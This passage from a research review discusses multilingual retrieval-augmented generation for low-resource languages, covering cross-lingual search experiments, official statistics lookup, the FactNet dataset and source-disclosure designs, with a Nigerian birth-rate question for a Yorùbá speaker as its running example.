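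Chen and colleagues recommend training on native text about regional history, institutions and customs instead of translations. For official statistics, Afolabi and colleagues call for adding the records to training data, but expect looking up the tables to work better. Lookup seems the stronger option for figures that change. If a model was trained on a figure of 4.8 and the next survey reported 4.2, the developer would have to update the model, whereas a database would need only a new row.

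### Searching in several languages and merging the results

Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025), in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, compared four ways to find Wikipedia passages for a question that isn't in English:

1. Search only in the language of the question.
2. Translate the question into English and search in English.
3. Search all the languages at once and give the model the five best passages.
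4. Do the same, but translate those passages into English before the model reads them.

In every method, the model answers in the user's language. With GPT-4o, searching all languages beat searching only the question's language by 3.6 points in high-resource languages and 6.6 points in low-resource ones. Translating the retrieved passages into English added another 3.7 points in the low-resource group. On one of the three tests, GPT-4o answered 60.4 percent of questions correctly with translated passages and 46.5 percent with a translated question. A mistranslated question can misdirect the whole search, while a mistranslated passage affects only one of the five retrieved.

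The test questions came from English datasets or extensions of them, which probably favors methods that use English. The collection also included no languages from sub-Saharan Africa. Telugu, the listed language with the fewest documents, had about 124,000, compared with 41 million in English.

*Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* reports separate results for two low-resource languages. Nine models answered 125 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, using up to ten web pages per question. The table shows their average accuracy with Cohere's search service.

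| Pages supplied | Basque (%) | Kazakh (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 54.4 |
| In the question's language | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| In English | 68.2 | 66.9 |
| Half in each | 76.0 | 75.7 |

Searching only in Kazakh was worse than not searching. (The paper gives a score of 40.4 for Kazakh pages alone, but the nine scores it lists average 48.2.) *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) likewise warns that searching only in a low-resource language may help little or even do harm, because the information often exists only in other languages.

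Oddly, Kazakh pages hurt on their own but helped alongside English ones. Perhaps the English pages supplied the medical information and the Kazakh ones helped the models connect it to the terms in the question. The mixture did at least as well as English pages alone for every model in both languages. It is a good default for international subjects such as medicine, but the experiment can't show how well it would work for a local subject such as a Basque custom.

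None of these experiments isolated the effect of searching in a related or neighboring language. A search to answer a Yorùbá question could include Hausa and Igbo pages, which may cover the same national events. Ranaldi and colleagues came closest to testing this, finding that adding all the other languages usually worked better than using only English and the question's language.

Merged results can also contradict one another. *CroSearch-R1* (Qi and Chen, 2026) trains a model to search repeatedly and use other languages as supplementary evidence, because simply joining the passages may not help. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a training penalty to reduce conflicts between languages. Such training could make a model better at combining sources, but someone would still have to decide whether to use the official 4.8 or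 Macrotrends' 5.076 as Nigeria's birth rate.

### When the search finds nothing

No search method can find a page that doesn't exist. If the page exists but the search engine hasn't indexed it, another engine may do better, as Cohere did in Basque.

Search can also miss a page that is in the index. According to *RAGSmith* (2025), dense retrievers may not cover a low-resource language at all, and keyword search works badly in languages such as Turkish, where a word takes many endings. Accents can cause similar trouble in Yorùbá, because a search that doesn't ignore them treats "Yorùbá" and "Yoruba" as different words. If the figure the user wants is in a table inside a long PDF, a program that splits the PDF into passages can separate the number from its column heading.

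### Looking up official figures

A database avoids the PDF problem. To write their questions about 54 African countries, Afolabi and colleagues had a program fetch statistics directly from the World Bank and the DHS Program, which supports surveys like Nigeria's. An assistant could use the same route:

1. The model turns the Yorùbá question into a request for a country, a statistic and a period.
2. The database returns the figure and the name of its source.
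3. The model writes a Yorùbá sentence around the figure.

This method addresses the knowledge effect directly because the model never has to recall the number. The researchers used the method to prepare correct answers, not to test an assistant, so its error rate in use is unknown. A model that misreads the question could still request the rural rate, 5.6, or the newer survey's 4.2. Sources also disagree, so the researchers chose one source for each statistic and used it for every country.

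Official databases hold only what somebody has measured and published. They would be no help with the clash between farmers and herders.

### FactNet and the people it leaves out

*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of facts, linking 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata to 3.01 billion places in 316 Wikipedia editions. A statement has a subject, a property and a value, such as Nigeria, capital and Abuja. A program looks for Abuja in the sentences, tables and summary box of each edition's article about Nigeria, and records the exact position of any match. It also groups statements that express the same fact.

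A search system could use these links to find a fact in one language and show the supporting sentence in another. The researchers trained a system on the links and compared it with one trained on ordinary Wikipedia text. Accuracy on an English trivia test rose from 67.8 to 71.2 percent, and the score for finding the right evidence on cross-language questions rose by 7.5 points.

People checked 4,200 of the links and judged 92.1 percent correct overall, but only 88.3 percent in the languages with the fewest resources. The program also missed an estimated 36 percent of the facts it should have found in those languages, compared with 17 percent in the best-resourced ones. Across all languages, the most common reason for missing a fact was different phrasing.

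FactNet also inherits Wikipedia's gaps. Five languages provide 63.4 percent of its evidence, while the 200 smallest together provide 2.7 percent. Men make up 77 percent of the people it describes. Europe and North America account for 52 percent of the subjects with a location, and East and South Asia for another 25 percent. The rest of the world, including all of Africa, accounts for less than a quarter.

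Some of the evidence is also not independent. Some summary boxes take their values from Wikidata, so a match between such a box and Wikidata confirms nothing. Where independence matters, Shen and colleagues recommend using only sentences as evidence, because people wrote them. That assumption is doubtful for some small editions, where programs or machine translation produced many of the articles. FactNet can show that a Yorùbá article contains a claim, but not that a Yorùbá reader has checked it.

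### Showing the source and its language

Better search and databases make correct answers more likely, but the user still can't tell what an answer rests on unless the assistant shows it. AI search products already display links. For a reader of Yorùbá, a more useful answer to the birth-rate question would include, in Yorùbá:

- **the answer:** 4.8 children per woman, for the three years before the survey interviews
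- **the source:** the National Population Commission's 2023–24 survey, a Nigerian report in English
- **the original passage:** the relevant English text or table row, beside a Yorùbá translation marked as unchecked machine output
- **the search:** no Yorùbá source found

The second line keeps the source's language separate from its origin, so the user doesn't mistake an English report for a foreign one. The last line describes only what the search returned, because the assistant couldn't support the much stronger claim that no Yorùbá source exists.

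The system should fill in the source and the original passage from its record of the pages it fetched, so that the model can't invent or alter them. Even a user who reads no English could then check that a figure in the answer, such as 4.8, matches the original, since it looks the same in both languages. To check that the figure covers the right years, they would need an accurate translation or someone's help.

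*Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) includes part of this design. Its system rates the quality of each translated passage and passes the rating to the model, which can then rely less on bad translations. Developers could show readers the same rating, although a program's rating of Yorùbá may be unreliable.

It is uncertain how much these labels would change what readers believe. The finding that verification tools can make chatbot users more skeptical is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that people would read or act on a note about language. A full panel of sources would also take up a lot of space on a phone, so assistants could show each source's name and language by default and show the passages when the reader taps.

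### The birth-rate question again

The table applies the remedies to the four bad replies that the Yorùbá speaker might get when asking for Nigeria's birth rate in 2023.

| Remedy | English source not disclosed | Wrong number | Invented local report | "I don't know," though the model answers in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and English reasoning | No help | Helps if the model has 4.8 in English | No help | May help |
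| Training on Nigerian tables | No help | May help, but untested | No help | May help |
| Search in Yorùbá and English | Makes disclosure possible | Helps if it finds the survey | Gives the model a real report to cite | Helps |
| Database of official statistics | Makes disclosure possible | Prevents it if the request is right | Gives the model a real source to cite | Prevents it if the request is right |
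| Source details filled in by the system | Prevents it | Makes some errors visible | Prevents it | No help |

For this question, the strongest combination is the database with source details added by the system. The database supplies 4.8, and the system shows the survey's name and its language, English. If the model requests the wrong survey, the user sees 4.2 beside the dates 2025–26 and may notice that they don't match 2023, the year they asked about.

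If the database is unavailable, the assistant can search in both languages. If it finds only the Nairametrics article, it would answer 5.076 and attribute the figure to Macrotrends, so the user would at least know that it isn't from the official survey. If it finds nothing, it can answer from memory and warn that it has no source, or abstain when its confidence is low. It shouldn't then offer a reference from memory, because a title search can't reliably distinguish an invented local report from a genuine one.

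Suppose the user asks instead about the birth rate in one neighborhood of Ibadan. A survey of 39,050 women across Nigeria is far too small to give a reliable figure for a single neighborhood, and extra training or translation wouldn't produce one. The assistant should say it found no figure for the neighborhood and offer the national rate, labeled as national.
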